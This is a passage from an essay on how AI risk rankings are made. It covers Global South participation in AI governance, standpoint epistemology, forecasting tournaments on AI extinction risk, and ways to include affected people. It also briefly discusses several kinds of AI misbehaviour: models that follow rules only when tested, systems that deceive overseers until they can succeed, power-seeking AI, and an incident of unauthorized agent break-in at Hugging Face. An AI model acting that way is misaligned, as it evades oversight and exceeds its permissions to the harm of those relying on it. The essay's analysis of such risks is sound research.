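All 14 strategies scored high on their emphasis on development. Nigeria's, for example, links AI to the country's goal of a trillion-dollar economy. But eight of them also scored medium or better on safety, so the ratings alone don't show that the strategies generally neglect it.

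When African governments discuss AI safety, they focus almost exclusively on what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks, which are present problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish these from "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

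This finding depends on how the two writers sorted the risks. They use Kenya to illustrate concern with proximate risks, yet Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural risks by the writers' own definition. They also give no figure for how often two readers agreed on a rating. They acknowledge that they measured what governments say, and that official strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the most engaged governments.

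One explanation for the neglect of AI safety is that it is a luxury good, which governments can afford only after they have dealt with electricity, schools and hospitals. Iluobe and Selvan open their paper with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". They accept that scarce resources explain part of the neglect, but argue that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

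The first part of Iluobe and Selvan's reply mostly supports attention to proximate risks, which these governments already discuss. They make a different argument for structural risks. Countries that sign contracts, build infrastructure and adopt standards now will find it hard to change course later, so if they wait, they may lose the chance to deal with dependence on foreign companies. This is a good reason to act early on dependence, but a weaker reason for a finance minister in Benin to spend money on misaligned AI, which Benin can do little to prevent alone. Iluobe and Selvan recognize this, and ask African governments to take part in international safety forums.

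### From exploitation to exclusion

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, fear that the Global South will have nothing left that anyone wants to exploit. Colonial economies were brutal, but they depended on people's labour. An economy run by artificial general intelligence might not, and whole populations could then lose both their income and their bargaining power.

Lechuga López and Lara expect exclusion to begin well before machines can do all the work. In their account, AI systems increasingly decide who gets loans, contracts and insurance, and favour people whose identity, transactions and output they can check. They call these people "machine-legible" and everyone else economically invisible. For example, a woman who sells vegetables for cash in Lagos might be refused a loan by a lender's software because she has no payment history. Without the loan, she can't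 expand enough to supply a supermarket, whose purchasing system would have recorded her deliveries. A year later she still has no payment history and remains outside the formal economy, although her work is as useful as before.

They describe three possible futures. In the best one, everyone has access to expert knowledge and it no longer matters where a person is born. In the worst, a few regions or individuals control production and need nothing from the rest of the world except land and minerals. In the middle one, which they think is the most plausible, present inequality slowly deepens without any obvious break.

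Lechuga López and Lara make a conceptual argument. Their only data are maps of income, corruption and population, and they don't show that AI lenders exclude more people than human lenders do. A loan officer might refuse the vegetable seller too. If her customers started paying by phone, software could even show a lender her income for the first time. A useful test would compare how many informal workers received loans before and after lenders adopted AI.

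Visibility also has dangers. Mohamed and colleagues list the digital identity systems of India and Kenya among their human rights concerns, and Segun and colleagues worry about police cameras. The vegetable seller might well want a bank to see her sales without wanting police cameras to record her face.

Lechuga López and Lara's worst case has features of both diffuse harm and tail risk. Like a diffuse harm, it would happen through millions of small refusals, but it could end with billions of people permanently shut out of the world economy. The Delphi panel would probably have split it between two categories: power centralization, and inequality and unemployment.

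### Who helps to write the rules

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) are more concerned with who takes part in decisions than with which risk is worst. They reviewed treaties, guidelines, national strategies and summits to see which countries had joined them. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalization.

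As of July 2025, none of the 16 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, was from the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it. This is limited evidence of exclusion, because countries outside the Council can sign and may have had reasons not to. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) quotes stronger evidence from a UN advisory body, which found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

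Participation can change the categories of risk as well as the ratings. The European Union's AI law sorts systems by how much risk they pose, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy instead sorts risks into four kinds: environmental, system-level, structural and "risks to African values". The last kind includes the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity, which a list written elsewhere could easily omit.

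Okolo and Raji recommend regional centres of expertise, rotating leadership of international forums, and public measures of inclusion. They want Global South countries to help start new agreements, since countries have little influence if they are only invited to sign a finished text. But their category is very broad, including both Tuvalu and China, which holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents, though they often treat China as an exception.

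Two newer bodies have more members from the South than the Delphi panel had:

| Body | Members counted | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, by region | 211 experts | 2 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, national advisers | 29 countries | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its share of the UN panel is about proportionate.

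*International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts Bengio led had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026). According to a British government notice about the report, the panel consists of nominees of the 30 nations invited to Britain's 2023 AI summit, plus three international organizations, so a country that Britain didn't invite had no seat of its own. The list of countries with advisers includes three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) but not the United States.

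The UN panel gives its members more control because they write the reports themselves. The General Assembly appointed them from more than 2,600 candidates on 12 February 2026, for three years. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists the members by nationality and says they serve in a personal capacity. The eight African members come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda.

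The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights, security and the management of AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes both co-chairs. Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said that the risks are too high and that the forces driving AI are not the ones that will deliver its benefits. The co-chairs were speaking to the press, not ranking risks, but the panel's wider membership has evidently not removed catastrophe from its concerns.

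Southern governments don't act as a single bloc. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Mills presents the vote as part of a Chinese-led push by the Global South. But the developing countries' negotiating group at the UN has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote in favour.

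### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth international AI summit in February 2026, after earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). More than 100 countries took part, and organizers recorded 600,000 participants. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed the final declaration by the close. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* later put the number at 91 countries.

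*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), by the African think tank Research ICT Africa, describes a shift over the four summits from a narrow idea of safety towards inclusion and development. This shift began before the New Delhi summit, so it is weak evidence that Southern leadership lowers the priority of tail risks. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, wrote before that summit that the original theme of safety had already given way to "action" in Paris and then to "impact".

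Although the India AI Impact Summit focused less on safety, it did not focus more on diffuse harms. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding* (2026), Amnesty International complained that the summit had secured no firm commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, found that the event, like its predecessors, combined general promises with a market for investment deals. Civil society again had little space. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026), Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, who had co-written the study of the Global Majority, describe criticism of corporate influence and of the physical exclusion of civil society.

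### What more Southern voices would do to the ranking

These papers give limited support to critics who expect the inclusion of Global South writers to lower the ranking of tail risks. Iluobe and Selvan ask for more attention to misaligned systems and concentrated power. Segun and colleagues want an African institute that can test the most advanced models, and the worst case Lechuga López and Lara describe would affect billions of people. Okolo and Raji do not rank the risks.

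Iluobe and Selvan say that governments discuss structural risks too little, but they don't estimate how likely those risks are and might still rank them below disinformation. The severe risks in these papers tend to be wars, coups and economic exclusion, with little discussion of human extinction. If writers like these joined a panel, they might raise its score for power centralization more than its score for rogue AI.

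The number of new members matters too. Suppose a panel of 200 gives a tail risk an average score of 3.5 and a diffuse harm 3.2. If 50 people from the Global South join, the diffuse harm moves ahead only if they rate it, on average, more than 1.2 points above the tail risk (200 × 0.3 / 50), a very large difference on a five-point scale. If 200 join, a difference of just over 0.3 is enough. Adding a few members would therefore rarely change the order of the list, whatever they believed. The new members could still change the result by giving the others new information or by adding a harm that the list had left out.

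### Who speaks for the poor

Governments in the Global South are sometimes the source of the harm. Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the state would use it against its opponents. A minister and an activist from Kampala would both count as Ugandan voices on a panel, but they would probably disagree about how serious a risk surveillance poses.

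So it matters who chooses the members. When countries negotiated the UN panel, the developing countries' group wanted governments to have more influence over how it was run and which experts were nominated. Rich countries firmly opposed this, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the group and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The proposal would have given Southern states more control, but a government that uses AI to watch its critics is unlikely to nominate those critics. The panel was made independent instead, but its independence is also limited, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

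Professionals may also live very differently from the people they write about. Segun and colleagues say that academics, civil society groups and experts in the diaspora do much of the work on African AI safety. One of those colleagues, Tegawendé Bissyandé, sits on the UN panel as a citizen of Burkina Faso, and their paper lists his affiliation as the University of Luxembourg. Okolo's organization is in Washington, Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying in Illinois, and Lechuga López and Lara work at institutions in New York, Abu Dhabi and Montreal. Lechuga López and Lara's own theory predicts that well-connected people from the South will stay inside the AI economy while the poorest drop out of it.

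Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at a 2026 effective altruism conference in London, so they may have learned their priorities from the community whose risk rankings critics want to correct. If so, their agreement with that community is weaker evidence. But Mohamed and Isaac worked for DeepMind when they criticized AI as colonial, and few critics would discount their paper for that reason. Anyone who accepts Southern writers as authentic only when they play down severe risks has decided in advance what the South thinks.

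Professionals can be reliable on some questions without representing anyone. A computer scientist in Accra can show that a safety test fails in a Ghanaian language, whether or not she is rich. She is in a worse position to say how a data labeller would compare low pay with losing the job, or whether either worries him more than a war fought with autonomous weapons. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against "speaking for the oppressed".

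The four recent papers draw on published research, official documents and, in one case, theory. None reports interviews with labellers, street traders or people denied a loan by an algorithm. Pollsters found enthusiasm for AI in Brazil, India and Nigeria, which suggests that optimistic governments may be closer to public opinion than their critics are. But online polls would miss most of the poorest people. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

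## Whether standpoint claims reach unprecedented risks

Critics of the AI risk rankings are on firmest ground when they talk about harms that people have already suffered. A claimant whose benefits an algorithm stopped can explain what that cost her, but it is much less obvious that she is well placed to judge the chance of AI killing everyone. A defender of the rankings could turn this doubt into an argument:

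1. The epistemic advantage that standpoint theory describes comes from experience of existing social relations.
2. Nobody has experienced an unprecedented catastrophe, such as human extinction caused by AI.
3. Therefore no social location puts anyone in a better position to judge how likely such a catastrophe is.

The first step is mostly right. Lidal Dror, for instance, limits the advantage to understanding how marginalization works.

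The second step is true of extinction but not of every tail risk. The Delphi panel ranked power centralization fourth, and many people have lived through the rise of a dictatorship. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts surveyed in mid-2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An activist in Kampala who has watched the police use cameras against the opposition knows something about how a government becomes authoritarian.

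Even for extinction, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two steps, because experience can help us judge how likely an event is without our having experienced events of that kind. A tenant who has never seen a house fire may know that the smoke alarms in her building don't work and that the landlord ignores letters about them. A fire scientist knows more than she does about how flames spread, but would need her information to estimate the chance of a fatal fire there.

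### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Technologists have never experienced an AI catastrophe either, so if inexperience disqualifies people who make standpoint claims, it also disqualifies engineers. Applying the same standard to both doesn't give the claimants an advantage, and engineers may have other knowledge that makes up for their lack of experience. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

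The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much expertise and forecasting skill help with such estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning.

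The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for long-range questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. This encourages careful thought about the arguments, but it could also reward someone for knowing what their friends believe. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

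The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct, or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For 2030 the figures were 0.02% and 0.0001%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

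The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12%. The Delphi panel also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, for which records are often missing.

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a comment quoting the full report under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts' higher estimates may therefore partly reflect the community they came from.

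The disagreement had little effect on priorities. When the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely may still want to spend more on it if others have neglected it.

### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

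This gives limited support to the technologists' claim to know more about AI. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore can't yet use accuracy about 2025 to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

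Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern in 18 months of later predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. But the experts also made some very large errors. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

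Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail there. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, predictions for 2025 were about right, on average, on AI test scores, though they underestimated companies' revenue.

The superforecasters' expectation of slow progress appears to explain only part of their disagreement with AI experts about extinction. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Participants gave estimates on the assumption that machines able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with nine times before.

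The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society over nine months, while the public's had hardly moved. It has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity or more:

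| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave lower long-range estimates than the 2022 experts, even though AI had advanced faster than most people expected. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the drop may not mean that anyone became less worried. The AI models have matched superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but they were trained on human writing about AI risk, so they are hardly an independent check on human views of it.

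### What technologists know about models

Technologists know things about AI that superforecasters and affected communities can't be expected to know. An engineer who trains models may know whether a model follows a rule only when it seems to be undergoing a test, or whether a safeguard that works on a small system fails on a larger one. Being poor, Ugandan or a benefits claimant doesn't help a person learn either of these things.

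Some people with this knowledge are very worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Experience with models makes such a warning worth investigating, but researchers learn much less from it about whether a ministry would connect an unreliable system to the power grid, or how quickly it would disconnect one.

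Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a correct forecast would therefore have been little help to the company. Technologists could similarly be right about what AI will be able to do in 2030 but wrong about who will use it and for what.

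### Institutions as links in a chain

Many routes to an AI catastrophe depend on what institutions do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has to pass through four links, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a sufficiently capable system | 0.8 |
| The system has a dangerous goal, or someone puts it to a dangerous use | 0.1 |
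| Institutions fail to stop it | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.25 |

The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose people who have lived under automated decisions report that agencies ignored warnings, staff were afraid to overrule the software and nobody had the authority to switch it off. If this persuades a panel to raise the third link to 0.8, the result becomes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.016, or 1.6%. Their testimony has raised the estimated risk of a catastrophe they have never experienced, although many critics expect testimony from affected communities to move the tail risk down the ranking.

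Testimony could also lower the estimate. A clerk might report that her agency's software crashes every month and that the staff keep working with paper files. If many essential services can do the same, the fourth link may be closer to 0.125, which would halve the original result to 0.5%.

Raising the probability of the third link from 0.5 to 0.8 takes fairly strong evidence. The odds that institutions will fail rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the testimony must be four times as likely if institutions would fail as if they would succeed. Testimony about one wrongly stopped benefit payment isn't that strong, since even a country with excellent emergency planning makes some of these mistakes. Evidence that many agencies kept faulty systems running after repeated warnings would come closer.

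The panel would also have to ask whether an agency's failures are evidence of how it would handle an emergency. Welfare offices can ignore claimants partly because claimants have little power. A system that threatened everyone would also threaten ministers and billionaires, who can reach regulators directly. Meredith Whittaker's complaint that society waits for a threat to reach the most privileged implies that institutions might respond better to a threat of extinction than to wrongful benefit decisions. But power would help less if the regulator didn't understand the software or if a contract allowed only the supplier to turn it off.

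The third link also has less room to rise than to fall. Even if institutions were certain to fail, the chance of catastrophe in this example would be only 2%. Technical disagreement can matter much more. If researchers disagree about whether the second link is 0.01 or 0.5, the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Testimony about institutions is unlikely to settle a dispute between people whose estimates differ by a factor of 160.

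Real estimates have a similar structure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar reproduces, considered AI systems that can plan and seek power, and gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build them
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them
- 40% that it is much harder to make safe versions than versions that seek power but look attractive to use
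- 65% that some of them seek power in unintended ways with severe effects, such as over $1 trillion of damage

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%, and further steps brought Carlsmith's estimate of an existential catastrophe down to 5%. His second probability is about human incentives, which someone can study without knowing how to train a model. A worker whose employer brought in unreliable software to save money has evidence about those incentives.

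Tournament participants also argued about institutions. Some thought people would recognize the danger of giving AI control over critical systems and refuse. Others thought people would hand over control because it was more efficient. The automation of welfare decisions is evidence for the second view, at least where the people harmed by mistakes are not the people who save money. The 2026 experts also considered institutions important, arguing that rapid progress would leave policy and society less time to adapt.

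Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found too little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, although any future with AI depends on all three. Their review leaves out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place, and most of the papers' discussion of AI predates the systems of 2025 and 2026. They recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is embedded in society today. The four-link example suggests that studying how AI is embedded could also help us estimate the worst outcomes.

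None of this requires asking affected people for a probability of extinction. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower, according to a discussion of the report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing can affect expert surveys too. A claimant's account of how an agency handled warnings is likely to be more useful than any probability she could give.

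### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

Some writers argue that some people have already experienced the end of a world. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples in North America have lived through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by other people. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (Whyte 2019) describes them as having to adapt rapidly to a completely different climate and ecosystem, without the plants, animals and seasons they had understood for generations.

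Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, adds that stories about a coming apocalypse can erase Indigenous peoples. A film about survivors in a ruined future may treat the loss of land, food and government as unprecedented, while some Indigenous people already regard the present as dystopian. Whyte writes about climate change, but describing an AI catastrophe as the first collapse of a human world would make the same mistake.

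This history shows what the destruction of a society does to the survivors and their descendants, which an expert who counts only deaths may underestimate. It also shows how a powerful government can fail to protect people or be the source of the danger. Without this history, a panel estimating whether institutions would protect everyone from a dangerous AI system might rely on evidence from places where institutions have usually protected people like the panel's members.

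The analogy has a limit, because the Potawatomi survived. Chipato and Chandler, who critically examine Indigenous and decolonial ideas of the future, quote the political theorist Jairus Grove: "The end of the world is never the end of everything." Human extinction would be the exception, since nobody would be left to adapt or remember.

Testimony from colonized peoples comes only from those with survivors. If ten societies suffered a similar attack and three left no survivors, all the accounts would come from the other seven, and a reader might conclude that societies always recover. The history of colonization can therefore help a panel understand a survivable collapse, but it can also make recovery look more certain than it is.

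The history of forced relocation can't show whether an AI system would have dangerous goals. Settlers wanted land, and governments wrote down many of their plans, but those records don't reveal what a future model will try to do. AI may resemble a colonial power in some ways and a faulty machine in others, and only evidence about AI systems can show which comparison is better. Anyone who treats colonization as a general precedent for what happens when a stronger group with different aims meets a weaker one would need that evidence to show that the precedent applies to AI.

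Whyte also warns about what people do when they believe a catastrophe is coming. *Against Crisis Epistemology* (Whyte 2022) describes American missionaries and teachers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries who broke up Indigenous families because they thought this would save souls from a spiritual catastrophe. Whyte sees a similar danger in responses to climate change. According to *Apocalypse from below*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury are among the environmental thinkers who hold that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, though some other theorists have tried to reclaim the idea of apocalypse for oppressed people.

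These warnings show that a panel should count the harm that emergency measures might cause, and people whose families suffered from earlier emergencies may be the first to notice it. For example, a panel could underestimate the harm from a worldwide system for monitoring computer use if none of its members had ever had reason to fear the police. The warnings don't show that a threatened catastrophe is improbable, because the missionaries' mistake was partly about souls, and a false belief about souls isn't evidence about AI.

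### AI incidents as partial precedents

The word "unprecedented" describes some AI risks less well than it did a few years ago. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but people estimating the chance that AI agents will take serious unauthorized actions no longer have to rely only on thought experiments.

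Harford makes a related point about forecasting. We can observe smaller events that kill people or cause financial losses, and we may learn something from them about larger ones. Forecasters expect more of these smaller events. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The median member of the public gave only 35%, although the public is often more worried about AI than experts are.

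Small events are a good guide to large ones when the same process causes both. Seismologists can estimate how often big earthquakes strike a region partly by counting small ones. AI may be different, because a system capable of deceiving its overseers might behave well until it had a good chance of success. Years without a serious incident would then give false reassurance. In terms of the four links, an incident can provide evidence that systems do dangerous things and that institutions are slow to stop them. It provides far less evidence about whether a much more capable system would then kill a large part of humanity.

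Different people witness different parts of an incident. Engineers and outside evaluators may have the records of what a model did, which people outside the company usually can't examine. The people affected know what stopped working and how long it took to notice the damage. The forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A nurse who has worked through a computer failure at a hospital could tell them how long her ward can manage without electronic records and whether the emergency plan helped.

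Evidence about institutions can also suggest that a risk is lower. Two days after the panel's survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. A state can evidently act quickly against an AI system it considers dangerous, although here it acted after Anthropic had released the models. The suspension also applied to people based on their nationality, regardless of what they used the models for. A foreign hospital that relied on one of the models could have told the government about a harm that officials in Washington might not have considered.

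### Severity, social links and technical links

How much a standpoint helps depends on which part of a risk someone is judging. For example, a terrorist attack with a pathogen designed using AI would be unprecedented, even though pandemics are familiar.

Social position can matter a great deal for judging how severe a pandemic would be. The number of deaths would depend partly on who could afford to stay at home, and a cleaner who went to work with a fever because she had no sick pay knows why official advice might fail. She may also know about losses that a death count would omit, such as children leaving school to look after relatives. Her knowledge would be less helpful if the pathogen killed everyone. Death on that scale would be terrible from every social position, and disagreements about the value of future generations are mainly moral.

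The likelihood of a catastrophic biological attack depends partly on how people and institutions behave. A terrorist might need to order genetic material from a company that doesn't check its customers, and an outbreak might spread because people distrust the health officials who warn them about it. A laboratory worker at the company could know that it skips the checks, and members of a community that officials have mistreated could explain why they wouldn't come forward for testing. Their reports justify changing an estimate of the risk once someone has checked how common these problems are. The estimate could rise or fall, so the reports give critics no general reason to expect that tail risks belong lower in the ranking.

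Other links are technical. A panel needs to know whether a model can supply a step that the terrorist couldn't work out alone, and whether a determined person could get around its safeguards. Standpoint theory gives little reason to expect marginalized people to be better at answering these questions. Some of them may have the relevant knowledge for other reasons. For example, a badly paid worker who rates a model's answers might have noticed that raters approve dangerous instructions because they have only a few seconds to read each answer. Engineers could use her report to design a specific test of whether the safeguard works.

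## Ways of giving affected people a part in the ranking

People harmed by AI systems often know things that would improve a risk ranking, but its makers have to find and use that knowledge. Writers on the subject have proposed four ways to do this: deferring to affected people, widening expert panels, asking the public to deliberate, and dividing the work between affected people and technical specialists. These proposals address different faults. A ranking may be unreliable, or its makers may have wronged people by disbelieving or misunderstanding them. It may also lack legitimacy because the people who bear the risks had no say in it.

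### Deference

Epistemic deference means adopting someone's judgment because of who they are, without weighing their reasons. For example, a panel might let its only member who has lived on benefits decide how severe the risk from automated welfare decisions is.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how a journalist named Helen offered him a story she had planned to write. Helen wasn't Black, and she thought she was the wrong person to write it because she had no idea what being Black was like. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she was imagining. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

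Táíwò traces his own route to that conversation. A 1965 American law opened immigration to more people from outside Europe but favoured skilled workers, such as his Nigerian parents. Growing up among educated immigrants helped him get into advanced classes at school, which helped him get into university. Each step excluded other people, so the members of a marginalized group who take part in influential discussions often differ from the rest of the group in the ways that matter most. He calls it "elite capture" when a group's most advantaged people control political agendas and resources, and he thinks habitual deference encourages it.

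To see how strong this selection can be, suppose an agency wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people, and 100 of them lose their homes. A panel invites all 1,000 to a meeting. One in 20 of those who kept their homes can come, but only one in 100 of those who lost them. So 45 people who kept their homes attend, and one who lost theirs. People who lost their homes are 10% of those invited but about 2% of those who attend, so a panel that deferred to the meeting would probably underestimate the harm.

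Táíwò accepts that deference is often better than what it replaced, since the person deferred to may well know more than the others taking part. But he would rather change who gets to take part. He also doubts that suffering usually teaches people much, and he objects that deferring can let people avoid responsibility for the decision.

Some philosophers defend deference. Pearlman and Williams imagine a non-binary person who says that pictures of mermaids and aliens on the doors of gender-neutral toilets are harmful. They think a hearer who isn't non-binary should normally accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has the relevant expertise. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, reply that such a hearer couldn't explain the judgment to anyone else or recognize a similar harm in another setting. They accept deference to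 climate scientists, whose conclusions anyone could in principle reach with enough time and work.

Tilton and Toole would give marginalized people's testimony special weight on subjects where marginalization is relevant, and treat a surprising claim as a reason to investigate. If a claimant said that an agency's software penalized people with irregular wages, a panel following this approach would ask the agency to compare outcomes for people with regular and irregular wages, whereas a deferential panel would record the claim as fact. The Cardiff University post on choosing informants takes a similar view of evidence, but leaves open whether there are moral reasons to defer further.

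The special weight also applies to views that critics of the rankings may not like. A benefits claimant who worried more about runaway AI than about her benefits would deserve the same curiosity, although her experience of the benefits system would give her less authority on runaway AI.

Deference can partly repair testimonial injustice by stopping a panel from unfairly dismissing a witness. It makes the ranking more reliable only if the panel defers to someone who knows the answer. It adds little legitimacy, because other affected people didn't choose the person who speaks for them. It also gives the panel no way to decide between two affected people who disagree.

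### Wider expert panels

An organizer could instead recruit a more varied panel and let its members argue. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) explain why this can help. They write mainly about people who label data and test AI systems, but much of their reasoning applies to people who rank risks.

People from different backgrounds can pool different knowledge, and they may also talk to one another differently. Members of a socially uniform group tend to overestimate how much knowledge and opinion they share, so they keep useful information to themselves. People in mixed groups expect disagreement and prepare for it. These benefits depend on how the group works, since a claimant who thinks the professors will ignore her may say nothing.

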